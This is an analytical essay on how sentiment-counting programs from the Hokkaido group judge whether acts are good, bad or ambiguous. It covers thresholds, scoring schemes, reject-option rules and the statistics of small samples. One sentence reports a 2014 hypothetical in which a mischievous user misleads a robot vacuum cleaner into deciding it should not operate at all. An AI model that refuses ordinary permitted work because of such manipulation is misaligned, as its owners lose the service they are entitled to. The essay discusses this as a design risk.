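In *Possible Usage of Sentiment Analysis for Calculating Vectors of Felific Calculus*, Rzepka and Araki (2013) adjusted the count for intensity, one of the factors in Bentham's calculus, instead of giving every mention the same weight. They collected 24 intensifiers, such as "very", and six words that weaken a statement, such as "a bit". An intensifier before a listed word added 0.5 to the match, and a weakening word subtracted 0.5.

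This weighting has a stronger effect than the 1.3 in the 2005 formula. "Very sad" counts as 1.5 and "a bit happy" as 0.5, so one person who is very sad cancels out three who are a bit happy. Without the weights, the positive share would be 75%. Rzepka and Araki planned a similar adjustment for certainty, in which words like "probably" could subtract 0.5 and words like "certainly" could add 0.5. If the program applied both adjustments, "perhaps a bit sad" would have a weight of zero.

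The group found it harder to decide how to handle time. They had collected words that show whether a consequence comes soon or later, but didn't use them because they had not agreed on how the words should affect the score. They had also built a program that converts durations into days, so that "busy for a whole year" becomes 365.2425 and rain from morning till evening becomes 0.4582. In 2009 they had suggested that the final score might be a sum of Bentham's factors. But if days were added to a count in which an ordinary word is worth 1, one busy year would outweigh hundreds of other reports. The designer would first have to make a moral judgement, which the blogs don't supply, about how many days of annoyance equal one arrest.

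### Ties and small numbers

An even split between positive and negative matches is ambiguous under any of the 2015 thresholds. Rzepka and Araki described the 49% and 51% thresholds as allowing no ambiguity, but a share of exactly 50% falls between them. With 50 matches or fewer, no other share does.

The 2013 rule also has to deal with ties between categories. For "stealing a girlfriend", sadness, dislike and excitement had three matches each. If the 50% refers to the top three categories, any two account for six of the nine matches, so the program keeps two and drops one. It calls the act bad if it keeps sadness and dislike, and ambiguous if it keeps excitement and either of the others. Unless the designer adds a rule for ties, the verdict may depend on the order in which the program stores the emotions.

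A minimum number of matches prevents verdicts based on almost nothing, although the three that Komuda and colleagues required are far too few to show what most people report. Small samples also raise the share of matches that must agree. If a verdict requires more than two-thirds, it needs all three matches out of three, three out of four (75%) or four out of five (80%). If one of the five matches for "killing 3 people" were for joy, the verdict could still be "bad", but two would make it ambiguous.

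### Equal or unequal thresholds

All the Hokkaido rules require the same majority for "good" as for "bad". A designer can instead set different thresholds for the positive and negative shares, as long as the two thresholds add up to more than 100%, so that no act can qualify as both good and bad.

Suppose an act needs a positive share of 80% to be judged good, but a negative share of only 60% to be judged bad. The matches listed in 2010 for "Eating beef" were 14 for joy, 8 for excitement and 7 for fear, a positive share of 76%. "Someone has killed a man" had a negative share of 75%. The equal thresholds of 2015 make eating beef good and the killing bad. With the 80% and 60% thresholds, the killing is still bad, but eating beef becomes ambiguous. Such a rule suits a designer who thinks wrongly approving an act is worse than wrongly condemning one.

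Rzepka and Araki's 2014 program also scored acts from −5 (very immoral) to +5 (very moral). A score gives more information than a verdict, but a robot still needs a threshold to decide whether to act. If it avoids ambiguous acts as well as bad ones, as Rzepka and Araki proposed, only the threshold for "good" affects what it does. The threshold for "bad" matters when the program reports its judgment to someone, for instance in the talking toy they had in mind, which would advise a child or warn the parents.

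## What happened when the threshold was moved

The Hokkaido group tested its programs by comparing their verdicts with ratings from a few volunteers. The ratings were numbers, so the group also needed thresholds to sort them into "good", "bad" and "ambiguous". When Rzepka and Araki tried different thresholds in 2015, they changed only the program's and kept those for the volunteers' ratings the same.

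### How people rated the acts

For the 2012 study, Rzepka and Araki used 72 acts. Many came from applied ethics textbooks, and others were milder variants, so the list included both killing a cow and eating one. Seven people, six men and one woman, rated each act from −5 (most unethical) to +5 (most ethical), with zero meaning no ethical significance. They could also mark an act as "context dependent". Acts with an average above +2.5 counted as good, those with an average below −2.5 as bad, and the rest as ambiguous.

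The raters' cutoff of +2.5 is stricter than the program's two-thirds majority, since it lies three-quarters of the way up the scale. Suppose five raters give an act +5 and two give it −5. Their average is +2.14, so the act is classed as ambiguous. If the program finds five positive matches and two negative ones, the positive share is 71% and its verdict is "good". The program then loses a point even though the blogs are divided the same way as the raters.

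The average also depends on how strongly people feel. If all seven raters give +2 to a small courtesy, such as holding a door open, the act is classed as ambiguous even though everyone thinks it is good. By contrast, if seven bloggers were all mildly pleased by the act, its positive share would be 100%.

The raters approached the task differently. Rzepka and Araki wrote in 2015 that "driving a car" made some raters think of getting to work or enjoying the drive, and others think of accidents. Some looked for two sides to everything and marked "eating a pig" as ambiguous because some people consider it unethical. The raters flatly contradicted each other on only two acts, taking revenge and going to a love hotel. Rzepka and Araki treated "context dependent" as ambiguous but did not explain how they counted it in the average. If they counted it as zero, three such marks could make an act ambiguous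 even when the other four raters gave it +4.

In 2012, about 22 of the 72 acts (30.5%) turned out ambiguous, so a program that called everything ambiguous would have been right 30.5% of the time. Rzepka and Araki had expected more ambiguous acts, because they thought that most acts depended on context. The paper doesn't divide the other 50 into good and bad, but its examples include kidnapping a child, causing a war and driving after drinking. If most of the 50 were bad, a program that always answered "bad" might have done quite well, and it is hard to judge the real program's accuracy without that comparison.

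### Results before 2015

The 2012 study compared sources of text and word lists, with the thresholds fixed. Its search-engine version had a recall of 72%, which here seems to mean that the program found something to judge by for 72% of the acts. It was right about 55.1% of those. The versions that searched the blog archive, using verb stems, did better with two of the three word lists:

| Source and word list | Correct verdicts |
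|---|---|
| Search engine, all acts it found | 55.1% |
| Search engine, only acts also found in the blogs | 62.5% |
| Blogs, 145 common emotion words | 77% |
| Blogs, words for social consequences | 70.3% |
| Blogs, full emotion dictionary | 40.7% |

Comparing 77% with 55.1% exaggerates the advantage of the blogs. The blog version found evidence for fewer acts, and these were apparently easier, because the search engine also did better on them. The fairer comparison is with 62.5%, which still leaves the blogs about 15 points ahead. The short and full emotion lists differ by much more, 36 points. Some of that gap may exist because the full list produced verdicts on harder acts, but cutting rare words probably mattered more than any reasonable change of threshold would have.

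These percentages come from small numbers of acts. In 2015 Rzepka and Araki gave the size of this set as 68 acts instead of 72, and the search-engine results fit 68 better, since 49 of 68 is 72% and 27 of 49 is 55.1%. The standard error, which measures how much a percentage typically varies by chance between samples, is about 7 points for 27 out of 49, so the program's accuracy on acts of this kind could easily be anywhere between 41% and 69%.

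In their 2013 study, Komuda and colleagues used 69 acts and nine raters, seven men and two women, with the same scale and the same cut-offs. They summarised the results as F-scores, which combine recall with precision, the fraction of the program's answers that are correct:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The search-engine version scored 0.502 and the blog version 0.520. Despite the similar scores, the blog version found evidence for far fewer acts, and its precision was 25 points higher on the acts that both versions found. Komuda and colleagues preferred the blog version because they wanted to use it in conversation, where ignoring an immoral remark seems more natural than misjudging one.

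In another 2013 paper, Rzepka and Araki introduced weights for intensity. On a list of 127 phrases, the emotion words had a precision of 78.2% and an F-score of 0.52, and the social-consequence words had 70.5% and 0.48. By the standard formula, recall must have been about 39% and 36%, so the program found something for only about two phrases in five, which the precision figures alone don't show.

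The highest figure from this period is also the hardest to trace. In 2014 Rzepka and Araki wrote that they had confirmed the accuracy of their approach in 77.8% of cases, and later in the paper that the computer agreed with people almost 78% of the time. They did not give the number of acts or raters, but referred to a 2012 conference paper on the "reverse engineering" of human behaviour. The 2013 paper with the 127 phrases gives an almost identical figure, 77.78%, for how often the program correctly linked acts to the instincts that might motivate them, such as curiosity or escape. Rzepka alone judged those links. The similarity could be a coincidence, especially as the emotion words had scored 77% for moral verdicts in 2012. But until someone establishes what the 77.8% measured, it shouldn't count as separate confirmation that the program agrees with people about morality.

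### Five ambiguity bands

For the 2015 study, Rzepka and Araki wanted to see whether a larger set of acts would change the results, so they asked two male students of information science, both aged 23, to write new acts and rate each other's. Adding these to the original 68 gave sets of 127 and 207 acts. The 139 new acts in the largest set, two-thirds of the total, therefore each had only one rating. If the students used the same scale and cut-offs, a single +3 made an act good, while a +2 left it ambiguous.

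The students had seen the original acts as examples and often produced variations on them. Some were useful, such as "eating beef". Others were not, such as "eating a car", whose consequences few bloggers are likely to have described. Rzepka and Araki traced that phrase to "driving a car" and "eating a cow".

Rzepka and Araki then recalculated the program's agreement with the raters using four new pairs of thresholds. The table gives their description of each band and, as an illustration, how many positive matches out of ten an act would need to be judged good.

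| Thresholds | Description | Positive matches needed out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 49% and 51% | no ambiguity allowed | 6 |
| 40% and 60% | slight ambiguity | 7 |
| 33.3% and 66.6% | the original thirds | 7 |
| 30% and 70% | big ambiguity | 8 |
| 20% and 80% | very big ambiguity | 9 |

With ten matches, the 40–60 band and the original band always give the same verdict. With fewer than ten, they can differ only when eight matches split five to three, or when the share is exactly one-third or two-thirds, where any difference depends on how the thresholds are rounded. The choice between these two bands therefore hardly matters for acts that bloggers rarely mention.

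Rzepka and Araki scored each band in three ways, which differ in how they treat neighbouring answers. An answer is neighbouring if the program or the raters chose "ambiguous" and the other chose "good" or "bad".

| Program compared with raters | Strict | Half-credit | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neighbouring answer | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Opposite answer (explicit error) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

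The 40–60 band had the best precision under both strict and half-credit scoring, ahead of the original thirds. Wider bands produced fewer explicit errors. Rzepka and Araki called the differences in precision "not that significant" and did not report a statistical test. They concluded that they needed to try more ranges and more acts, and to have more people rate the new acts.

Widening the band can only reduce the number of explicit errors or leave it unchanged, whatever the data, because it can turn "good" or "bad" into "ambiguous" but never "good" into "bad" or the reverse. The loose score, which counts everything except explicit errors as correct, can therefore only rise or stay the same. Only the strict and half-credit scores could have peaked at a band of intermediate width, so the evidence for 40–60 comes from them.

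### How few acts decide the comparison

If a program is right about half the time, the standard error of its accuracy is about 3.5 percentage points when it judges 207 acts and about 6 when it judges 68. Since the program found nothing for some acts, the real uncertainty is larger. The acts also overlap. Someone who objects to eating a cow will probably object to eating beef, and the evidence for both may come from the same bloggers, so 207 acts provide less information than 207 unrelated ones would.

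These standard errors apply to the accuracy of one band, not to the difference between two. Both bands judge the same acts from the same matches, so most verdicts are identical. Moving the thresholds from the original thirds to 40% and 60% changes the verdict only for acts with a positive share between 33.3% and 40% or between 60% and 66.6%, which go from ambiguous to good or bad. Under strict scoring, the 40–60 band gains a point for each of these acts that the raters put on the same side and loses a point for each that they found ambiguous. If the raters put an act on the opposite side, the score doesn't change, because both verdicts are wrong.

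Rzepka and Araki did not report how many acts changed, but an invented example gives an idea of the scale. Suppose the program found matches for 105 of the 207 acts, and their positive shares were spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The two gaps cover about 13% of that range, so about 14 acts would change. Suppose eight of these were correct only under the 40–60 band, four only under the original thirds, and two under neither. The 40–60 band would then lead by four acts, or nearly 4 percentage points. But if the two bands were equally good, a split at least as uneven as eight to four would happen by chance about 39% of the time. The split would have to be ten to two before that probability fell below 5%.

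The experiment gives only weak evidence that 40–60 is better than the original thirds, because Rzepka and Araki picked the winning band on the same acts they used to score it. The best of five bands usually owes part of its lead to luck and tends to do worse on new acts. They had also just chosen which neighbouring sentences to search by comparing results on the full set. The evidence is somewhat stronger because the 40–60 band beat both narrower and wider ones, as one would expect if the best band lies somewhere in the middle. A better test would have been to choose the band on the original 68 acts and then measure it on the 139 new ones, although the result would then have depended mostly on the opinions of two students.

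The result also depends on the cut-offs for the human ratings, which stayed at ±2.5 throughout. With cut-offs of ±1.5, fewer acts would count as ambiguous, and a program that rarely answered "ambiguous" would probably agree with the raters more often. The best band could then be narrower than 40–60. Changing the questions might have a similar effect. Rzepka and Araki thought that short phrases were hard to judge because everyone imagines a different situation, and proposed using very short stories instead. If a story explained why someone stole a car, for example, raters would have less reason to answer that it depends.

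### The new program against the old one

For their final comparison, Rzepka and Araki returned to the 68 acts and the original thresholds to compare the 2015 program with the 2012 one. The F-score fell slightly, from 0.467 to 0.445, but explicit errors fell from six to two. The 2015 program gave correct or neighbouring answers for all six acts behind the old errors. Its own two errors, on preventing a war and preventing conception, were new.

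This improvement is more convincing than the difference between the bands, because the thresholds were the same and the program still gave an answer on all six acts it had got badly wrong. However, it rests on eight acts, six better and two worse. If neither program were more prone to explicit errors than the other, a split at least this uneven would occur about 29% of the time. The new program also differed from the old one in its verb forms, search software, word lists and treatment of negation, so the comparison can't show which change helped.

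F-scores of this kind are comparable only within a study, so the 0.467 does not show a decline from the 0.520 that Komuda and colleagues reported for a blog-based version in 2013. Their study had one more act and two more raters, and may have used different settings.

### When no act is ambiguous

In 2016 the group applied the method to a narrower question, whether an act deserves praise, and a different threshold worked best. Rzepka, Matsumoto and Araki reported in *Praiseworthy Act Recognition Using Web-based Knowledge and Semantic Categories* that a simple majority, a single threshold of 50%, worked better than thresholds of 40% and 60%. They did not give the scores for the 40–60 band.

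The way Rzepka and colleagues chose the acts may explain much of this. Three judges, a woman in her fifties, a male university student and a schoolgirl, labelled 119 automatically generated acts as praiseworthy, not praiseworthy or hard to tell. The researchers kept only the 54 acts on which at least two judges agreed and the third did not contradict them. The same judges then wrote 64 more acts, half praiseworthy and half not. Since the test contained no ambiguous acts, the answer "ambiguous" could never be correct. An ambiguity band could still have prevented some errors, but only by withholding answers.

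Using the emotion and social-consequence words together, the program found matches for 45 of the 54 generated acts and was right about 68.9% of them. It found matches for 44 of the 64 written acts and was right about 90.9% of them. If the acts it could not judge count as failures, it was right about 40 of the 64 written acts, or 62.5%. The 90.9% is not directly comparable with the 77% of 2012, because nearly a third of the acts in 2012 had been ambiguous to the raters, and Rzepka and colleagues had now removed such acts or asked for clear ones from the start.

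The researchers raised the best score to 94% by giving extra weight to words from certain categories of meaning, such as "helping" and "profit or loss". They found which categories tended to go with praise by searching the blogs for the acts that the judges had already labelled, then tried several combinations of weights and kept the most accurate. Because they tuned the program on the same acts they tested it on, the 94% is probably higher than its score would be on new acts.

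## When to give no answer

The best ambiguity band in the Hokkaido tests depended on which acts the researchers chose and how they scored the answers. A designer can also work out the band directly by comparing the harm of a wrong verdict with the harm of giving none.

This calculation needs q, the probability that the act is good given what the program has found. According to a column in CHANCE, a statistics magazine, that compares ethical dilemmas with statistical classification, ethical decisions ultimately have no "true answer" and so, strictly speaking, no error rates, although many ethical questions become clear in hindsight. But the calculation only needs some standard for checking the verdicts. In the Hokkaido tests that standard was the raters' average, so q is the probability that the raters would call the act good. This differs from the positive share, which is 100% when the program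 finds only two matches and both are positive, even though plenty of doubt remains.

### Thresholds from the costs of mistakes

Let A be the cost of calling a bad act good, B the cost of calling a good act bad, and d the cost of abstaining. Assume for now that every act is either good or bad and that a correct verdict costs nothing. The expected cost of an answer, meaning its average cost over many acts with the same q, is then:

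- "good": (1 − q) × A
- "bad": q × B
- no verdict: d

Answering "good" has no greater loss than abstaining if (1 − q) × A is at most d, so q must be at least 1 − d/A. Answering "bad" has no greater loss than abstaining if q is at most d/B. The program should abstain when q is between d/B and 1 − d/A.

In an invented example, a program judges whether it is good or bad to tell a friend that her business plan will fail. If q is 70% and either mistake carries a penalty of 1, the expected penalty is 0.3 for answering "good" and 0.7 for answering "bad". The program should answer "good" if the penalty for abstaining is one-third, but give no verdict if it is only 0.2.

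The Hokkaido group did not derive its thresholds from costs. But if both mistakes cost 1, and if the positive share is treated as q for the sake of argument, each pair of thresholds corresponds to one value of d:

| Thresholds | Cost of abstaining (d) | Abstentions as costly as one wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 49% and 51% | 0.49 | about 2 |
| 40% and 60% | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| one-third and two-thirds | 1/3 | 3 |
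| 30% and 70% | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| 20% and 80% | 0.2 | 5 |

Choosing between the two-thirds rule and the 40–60 band therefore means deciding whether a wrong verdict is as bad as three abstentions or only two and a half. Few designers could say which they believe. If abstaining is at least half as bad as a mistake, the band disappears, because even a coin toss between "good" and "bad" is wrong only half the time.

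The two mistakes may not be equally bad. Suppose approving a bad act is five times as bad as condemning a good one, so A = 5 and B = 1, and d = 0.4. The program should answer "good" only if q is at least 1 − 0.4/5, or 92%, and "bad" only if q is at most 40%. The lower threshold would be the same with A = 1, because A does not affect the choice between "bad" and abstaining.

A designer can also run the calculation backwards, from a rule's thresholds to the assumptions behind them. If a rule requires a positive share of 80% for "good" and a negative share of 60% for "bad", then d/A is 0.2 and d/B is 0.4. These thresholds imply that approving a bad act is twice as serious as condemning a good one.

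### Chow's rule

This way of setting thresholds is much older than machine ethics. C. K. Chow developed it for machines that recognise characters and can reject one they cannot read. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions to find the best possible recognition system, and his 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections is the usual reference for Chow's rule. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) explain in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that the rule takes the verdict with the lowest expected loss, but abstains if that loss is higher than the loss from abstaining.

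The rule assumes that the program knows q. No counting program does, but it only has to know on which side of a threshold q lies. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of an abstention cost of 0.2, where any probability above 80% leads to the same answer, whether it is 88% or 96%. Franc and colleagues also show that a score is good enough if it correctly ranks the inputs from least to most risky. If the program does make fewer mistakes on acts with more lopsided shares, the designer can find a suitable threshold for the share by trying different values on acts that people have already rated. That threshold could be 75% even if the costs set the threshold for q at 60%.

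*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer achieves the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes separate thresholds for the different classes. Errors in the estimates are therefore a second reason for a counting program to treat "good" and "bad" differently. If bloggers prefer to write about pleasant experiences, the positive share will be too high for most acts, and the program should require a larger majority for "good" even if both mistakes are equally serious.

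### Error against coverage

It is hard to put a number on d. Franc and colleagues mention applications in which the harm from mistakes and the harm from rejections are measured in different units, and this seems normal in ethics. For example, there is no common unit for comparing the harm of leaving a child's question unanswered with the harm of giving bad moral advice.

A designer who can't state the costs can instead limit how often the program may be wrong. This approach is common in *selective classification*, the study of programs that answer only some of their inputs. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes such a program as a pair of functions, one that produces a verdict and one that decides whether to release it. Researchers judge the pair by its coverage and its selective risk, which, if all mistakes count equally, is the fraction of released verdicts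 that are wrong. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage, and *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) credits it to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010).

As an invented example, imagine 100 acts in five groups of 20. In the easiest group, the program's preferred verdict has a 95% chance of being right, and in the others the chance is 85%, 75%, 65% and 55%. The program starts with the easiest group and adds the others one at a time:

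| Hardest group it answers | Coverage | Expected wrong verdicts | Error among its verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 1 | 5% |
| 85% | 40% | 4 | 10% |
| 75% | 60% | 9 | 15% |
| 65% | 80% | 16 | 20% |
| 55% | 100% | 25 | 25% |

Franc and colleagues proved that whether a designer fixes the penalty for abstaining, the highest acceptable error or the lowest acceptable coverage, the resulting strategy is to answer when the risk is below some threshold and abstain when it is above. In the table, the program answers the three easiest groups with an abstention penalty of one-third, a maximum error of 15% or a minimum coverage of 60%.

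Ties complicate the strategy. To reach a coverage of exactly 70%, the program would have to answer half of the 65% group. Those acts are all equally risky, so the solution in the proof is to pick among them at random. Ties would be common in a counting program, because ten matches can produce only eleven different shares. Random choice is reasonable when a character reader has to reject some smudges, but it would be harder to defend in a program that condemned one person's act and gave no verdict on another's when the evidence was the same. A designer would probably do better to settle for a coverage of 60% or 80%.

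*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* aims to use labelled examples to choose the threshold that gives the highest coverage while keeping the error below a target, with a chosen level of confidence. The Hokkaido test sets were too small for a strict target. If a program gave 40 verdicts on a random sample of acts and all were correct, we could rule out only error rates above about 7% with 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 1% would take about 300 verdicts without a mistake.

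### What the 2015 scores reward

In the 2015 study, the raters could also find an act ambiguous, so "ambiguous" was sometimes the correct answer and not just a refusal to answer. Let g, a and b be the probabilities that the raters find an act good, ambiguous or bad, which add up to 1. Rzepka and Araki did not analyse which answers their three scoring schemes encourage, but this follows from the points that each scheme awards. The expected scores are:

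| Program's answer | Strict | Half-credit | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | g | g + a/2 | g + a |
| "ambiguous" | a | 1/2 + a/2 | 1 |
| "bad" | b | b + a/2 | b + a |

Under strict scoring, the program does best by choosing the most likely of the three answers. Under half-credit scoring, "good" is a better answer than "ambiguous" only if g is more than one-half, and "bad" is better only if b is more than one-half. Under loose scoring, a program that always answers "ambiguous" gets a perfect score.

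The best answer for an act can therefore depend on the scoring scheme. If g is 45%, a is 35% and b is 20%, "good" is the best answer under strict scoring because 45% is the largest share. Under half-credit scoring, "good" has an expected score of 0.625 and "ambiguous" has 0.675, so the program should answer "ambiguous".

Half-credit scores also look better than they are. A program that always answered "ambiguous" would score about 65% on the 2012 set, with full credit for the 30.5% of acts that the raters found ambiguous and half credit for the rest. A program that scored 60% on similar acts would therefore do worse than one that never gave a definite answer.

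The schemes imply odd penalties for abstaining. When the raters are certain to find an act either good or bad, strict scoring penalizes an abstention as much as an explicit error, half-credit scoring penalizes it half as much, and loose scoring doesn't penalize it at all. Under Chow's rule, there is no reason to abstain at the first two penalties and no reason to answer when the penalty is zero. "Ambiguous" can therefore be the better choice under strict or half-credit scoring only if the raters might themselves find the act ambiguous. The success of the 40–60 band in 2015 shows how well it matched the raters' use of the middle category, and is a poor guide to how cautious a robot should be.

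A test of caution would penalize the program for each explicit error and each abstention, using penalties the designer chose beforehand. The 2015 program made two explicit errors, compared with six for the 2012 program. If the penalty for an abstention is one-third of the penalty for an explicit error, making four fewer errors would offset up to twelve additional abstentions.

### Three reasons to abstain

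A program may abstain because it has found too few cases, because people disagree about the act, or because the verdict depends on something missing from the input. If the program outputs "ambiguous", the user can't tell which reason applies, although each calls for a different response.

If there are too few cases, the program should search further. In 2013, Komuda and colleagues at least recorded this situation separately, as a retrieval failure. The program could try synonyms or other sources, and Rzepka and Araki planned to check what bloggers wrote against scientific papers and legal documents. But a longer search takes time. The 2015 program needed an average of 4.38 seconds per judgement, and Komuda and colleagues found that a deeper analysis of the sentences took minutes and sometimes hours, too slow to be useful in a conversation. They were considering doing the analysis in advance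 and storing the results.

The value of a longer search depends on whether it could change the program's decision. Suppose that q is 50%, either mistake carries a loss of 1 and abstaining carries a loss of 0.4. If more text would move q to either 10% or 90%, the expected loss would fall from 0.4 to 0.1, so the search would be worthwhile if the loss from waiting were below 0.3. If q would stay between 40% and 60% whatever the program found, the program would abstain anyway and the search would gain nothing.

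More text doesn't help the program choose between "good" and "bad" when people really disagree, as the raters did about taking revenge. A thousand evenly divided posts are just stronger evidence of the disagreement than ten. The program should then report the split, for example that about half the writers approve, because an average would hide it. Seven ratings of zero mean that nobody sees a moral issue, but three ratings of +5, three of −5 and one of zero have the same average.

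Rzepka and Araki merged the ratings "no ethical valence" and "context dependent" into one ambiguous category, partly to make processing easier and partly because they had noticed that almost any act can have moral significance in some context. Merging them is reasonable for scoring a test, but a robot that avoids ambiguous acts would also avoid morally neutral ones, which include most housework.

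When a program lacks the context to judge an act, it should ask for details. Komuda and colleagues write that people condemn stealing a car, especially if the thief wants to sell it or go for a joyride, but would be less harsh if he had used it to drive a woman in labour to hospital. In 2014 Rzepka and Araki gave the example of being asked for an opinion of a friend's new partner. Many people would lie, but many would warn the friend if they knew of something dark in the partner's past. A program could ask what the car was for, or what the user knows about the partner.

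Komuda and colleagues deliberately designed their agent to judge an act on the information provided, without asking further questions. They argued that this resembles human moral judgement because people don't ask further questions either. People do often judge hastily, but someone whose friend says "I stole a car last night" will very probably ask why.

An even split can come from disagreement or from missing context, and to tell which, the program has to look for a detail that separates the cases. Imagine 100 reports of lying to a friend, half of them positive. Forty mention a surprise party, and 36 of those are positive, while only 14 of the other 60 are. The positive share is 90% with a party and 23% without one, so asking the user what the lie was for would probably let the program give an answer. If both shares had been near 50%, asking about the party would not have helped. A program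 that tries hundreds of details will find some that separate the reports by chance, so it should check any promising detail on new reports before asking users about it.

### After abstaining

When a conversational system abstains from judging a remark, the easiest response is to say nothing, and Komuda and colleagues preferred this to misjudging the remark. Silence is sensible after a tasteless joke, since it does little harm and a wrong accusation would annoy the user, but it is much less sensible when a user who has just drunk six beers says he is about to drive home.

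*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) presents a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of abstaining varies by input. A talking robot could use a low value of d for jokes and a high one for remarks about driving, but it would then have to recognise a dangerous remark before deciding whether to judge it, and recognising danger is a large part of the problem the robot was meant to solve. Komuda and colleagues had planned an artificial moral adviser that may work better. It would suggest that the user reconsider an act, without calling the act good or bad. The man with the six beers would at least hear an objection, even if the program had not reached a verdict.

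For physical acts, Rzepka and Araki proposed in 2014 to avoid the act when opinions are divided. This usually leaves things as they are, so a person can still decide later. However, inaction has consequences too. Asimov's First Law, which Komuda and colleagues quote, forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction.

A robot that avoids ambiguous acts as well as bad ones can only act or not act. Let q be the probability that an act is good, A the loss from doing a bad act, and M the loss from leaving a good act undone. The expected loss is (1 − q) × A from acting and q × M from not acting, so the robot should act if q is at least A / (A + M). A threshold of two-thirds is right if doing a bad act is twice as bad as failing to do a good one.

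This ratio varies widely between acts. If an old man has fallen and failing to call an ambulance would be 50 times as bad as calling one needlessly, the robot should call even if the probability that he needs it is only 2%. If he asks for a pill from an unlabelled bottle, and giving him the wrong one would be 50 times as bad as leaving him without the right one, the robot should be 98% sure before handing it over. A two-thirds majority is therefore much too high a threshold for calling the ambulance and much too low for handing over the pill.

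Rzepka and Araki recognized in 2005 that either acting or doing nothing could be a mistake. They doubted that a robot that did nothing about an intruder would be useful, but they also asked whether an intruder hurt by the robot could sue its owner or programmer, and whether he could still sue if most of society had decided the action. In 2014 they described how a robot could become too cautious if a mischievous user misled it. The user might keep telling a robot vacuum cleaner that dust is "people" and cleaning is "killing", until it concluded that it should not operate at all.

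The penalty for abstaining, d, also depends on who else is there to decide. If the owner is in the room, d might be only 0.1, which gives thresholds of 10% and 90% when both mistakes have a penalty of 1. A robot that is alone has to phone the owner and wait, so d might rise to 0.45. If nothing else changed, the thresholds would move to 45% and 55%, and the robot would follow slimmer majorities when alone. This is the opposite of the restraint that Rzepka and Araki wanted from common sense in 2005. But an absent owner can't stop a mistake either, so A should rise as well. With A = 5 and B = 1, the robot would need 91% to answer "good" and would answer "bad" at 45% or below. Between those thresholds, it would phone the owner and leave the act undone while it waited.

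## How much evidence a majority carries

The cost calculation requires q, the probability that an act is good. The positive share is a poor estimate of q, even if every blogger is honest and the program marks every report correctly.

### Five out of seven

Suppose a program finds seven reports from people who lent money to a relative, five positive and two negative. The positive share is 71%, so the act passes a two-thirds threshold. But a different seven reports might have included only four positive ones, and the program would then have called the loan ambiguous. The designer wants to know the true share, meaning the positive share in an unlimited supply of reports of the same kind.

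The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate a range for the true share from a sample. At the 95% level, it contains the true share in about 95 of every 100 samples. For five positive reports out of seven, it runs from 36% to 92%, so it is quite possible that most people who lend money to relatives regret it. For 500 out of 700, it runs from 68% to 75%, entirely above two-thirds. A rule based only on the share gives the same verdict for both results.

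A Bayesian calculation expresses the same doubt as a single probability. It starts from a prior, which describes what the designer believes before the search. If the prior is uniform, treating every true share of positive cases from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then after P positive and N negative cases the true share has a beta distribution with parameters P + 1 and N + 1. The probability that the true share exceeds two-thirds is about 53% after five positive cases out of seven, and over 99% after 500 out of 700.

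A designer can therefore require a confident share instead of a bare one. In the interval version of the rule, the program answers "good" only if the lower end of the Wilson interval is above the threshold. With n cases and a threshold of T, this means that

P > nT + 1.96 × √(nT(1 − T)).

The first term is the bare threshold and the second is a safety margin. In the Bayesian version, the program answers "good" only if there is at least a 95% probability that the true share is above T. With a two-thirds threshold, the rules need the following numbers of positive cases:

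| Cases found | Bare share | Interval version | Bayesian version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | impossible | 7 |
| 10 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 14 | 18 | 17 |
| 100 | 67 | 76 | 75 |
| 700 | 467 | 492 | 488 |

The Bayesian version is slightly easier to satisfy because it allows a 5% chance that the true share is too low, while a 95% interval leaves only about 2.5% on each side. Three matches, the minimum in the 2013 rule, can't satisfy either version even if all three agree.

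This caution lowers coverage. If five in every seven reports were still positive, the interval version would need 378 reports to classify the loan as good. It would also abstain on some acts that seem easy. Of the 63 matches that the 2010 table lists for "someone has killed a man", 47 are negative, but the rule requires 50, so it would classify the killing as ambiguous. With a threshold of 50%, 40 negative matches would be enough. A designer who adds a confidence requirement may therefore also want to lower the threshold.

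The prior also matters when there are few cases. If most acts the program has judged had positive shares near 50%, the designer could start each new act with ten imaginary positive cases and ten imaginary negative ones. The estimated share for five positive cases out of seven then falls to 15 out of 27, or 56%, while the estimate for 500 out of 700 stays at 71%.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Even if the program had the true share, it would still need information about how reliable the reports are. If bad acts produced positive reports as often as good acts do, a share of 71% would be no evidence.

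The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet worked out in 1785 when a majority of judges is likely to be right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), his theorem makes these assumptions:

- There are two possible answers, and one of them is correct whatever the judges decide.
- Every judge has the same competence r, which is above one-half.
- The judges are independent, so learning that one is right doesn't change the probability that another is.

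If these assumptions hold, the probability that the majority is right increases with the number of judges and approaches 100%. For an odd number of judges n, it is

Σ [n! / (h! (n − h)!)] × r^h × (1 − r)^(n − h),

where the sum runs over every number of correct judges h greater than n/2. With three judges and a competence of 0.6, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time.

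| Judges | Competence 0.4 | Competence 0.51 | Competence 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 51% | 60% |
| 3 | 35.2% | 51.5% | 64.8% |
| 11 | 24.7% | 52.7% | 75.3% |
| 101 | 2.1% | 58.0% | 97.9% |
| 1,001 | almost 0% | 73.7% | almost 100% |

The column for 0.4 mirrors the column for 0.6. When competence is below one-half, the majority of a larger crowd is more likely to be wrong, so a designer who responds to bad verdicts by searching more blogs will make them worse.

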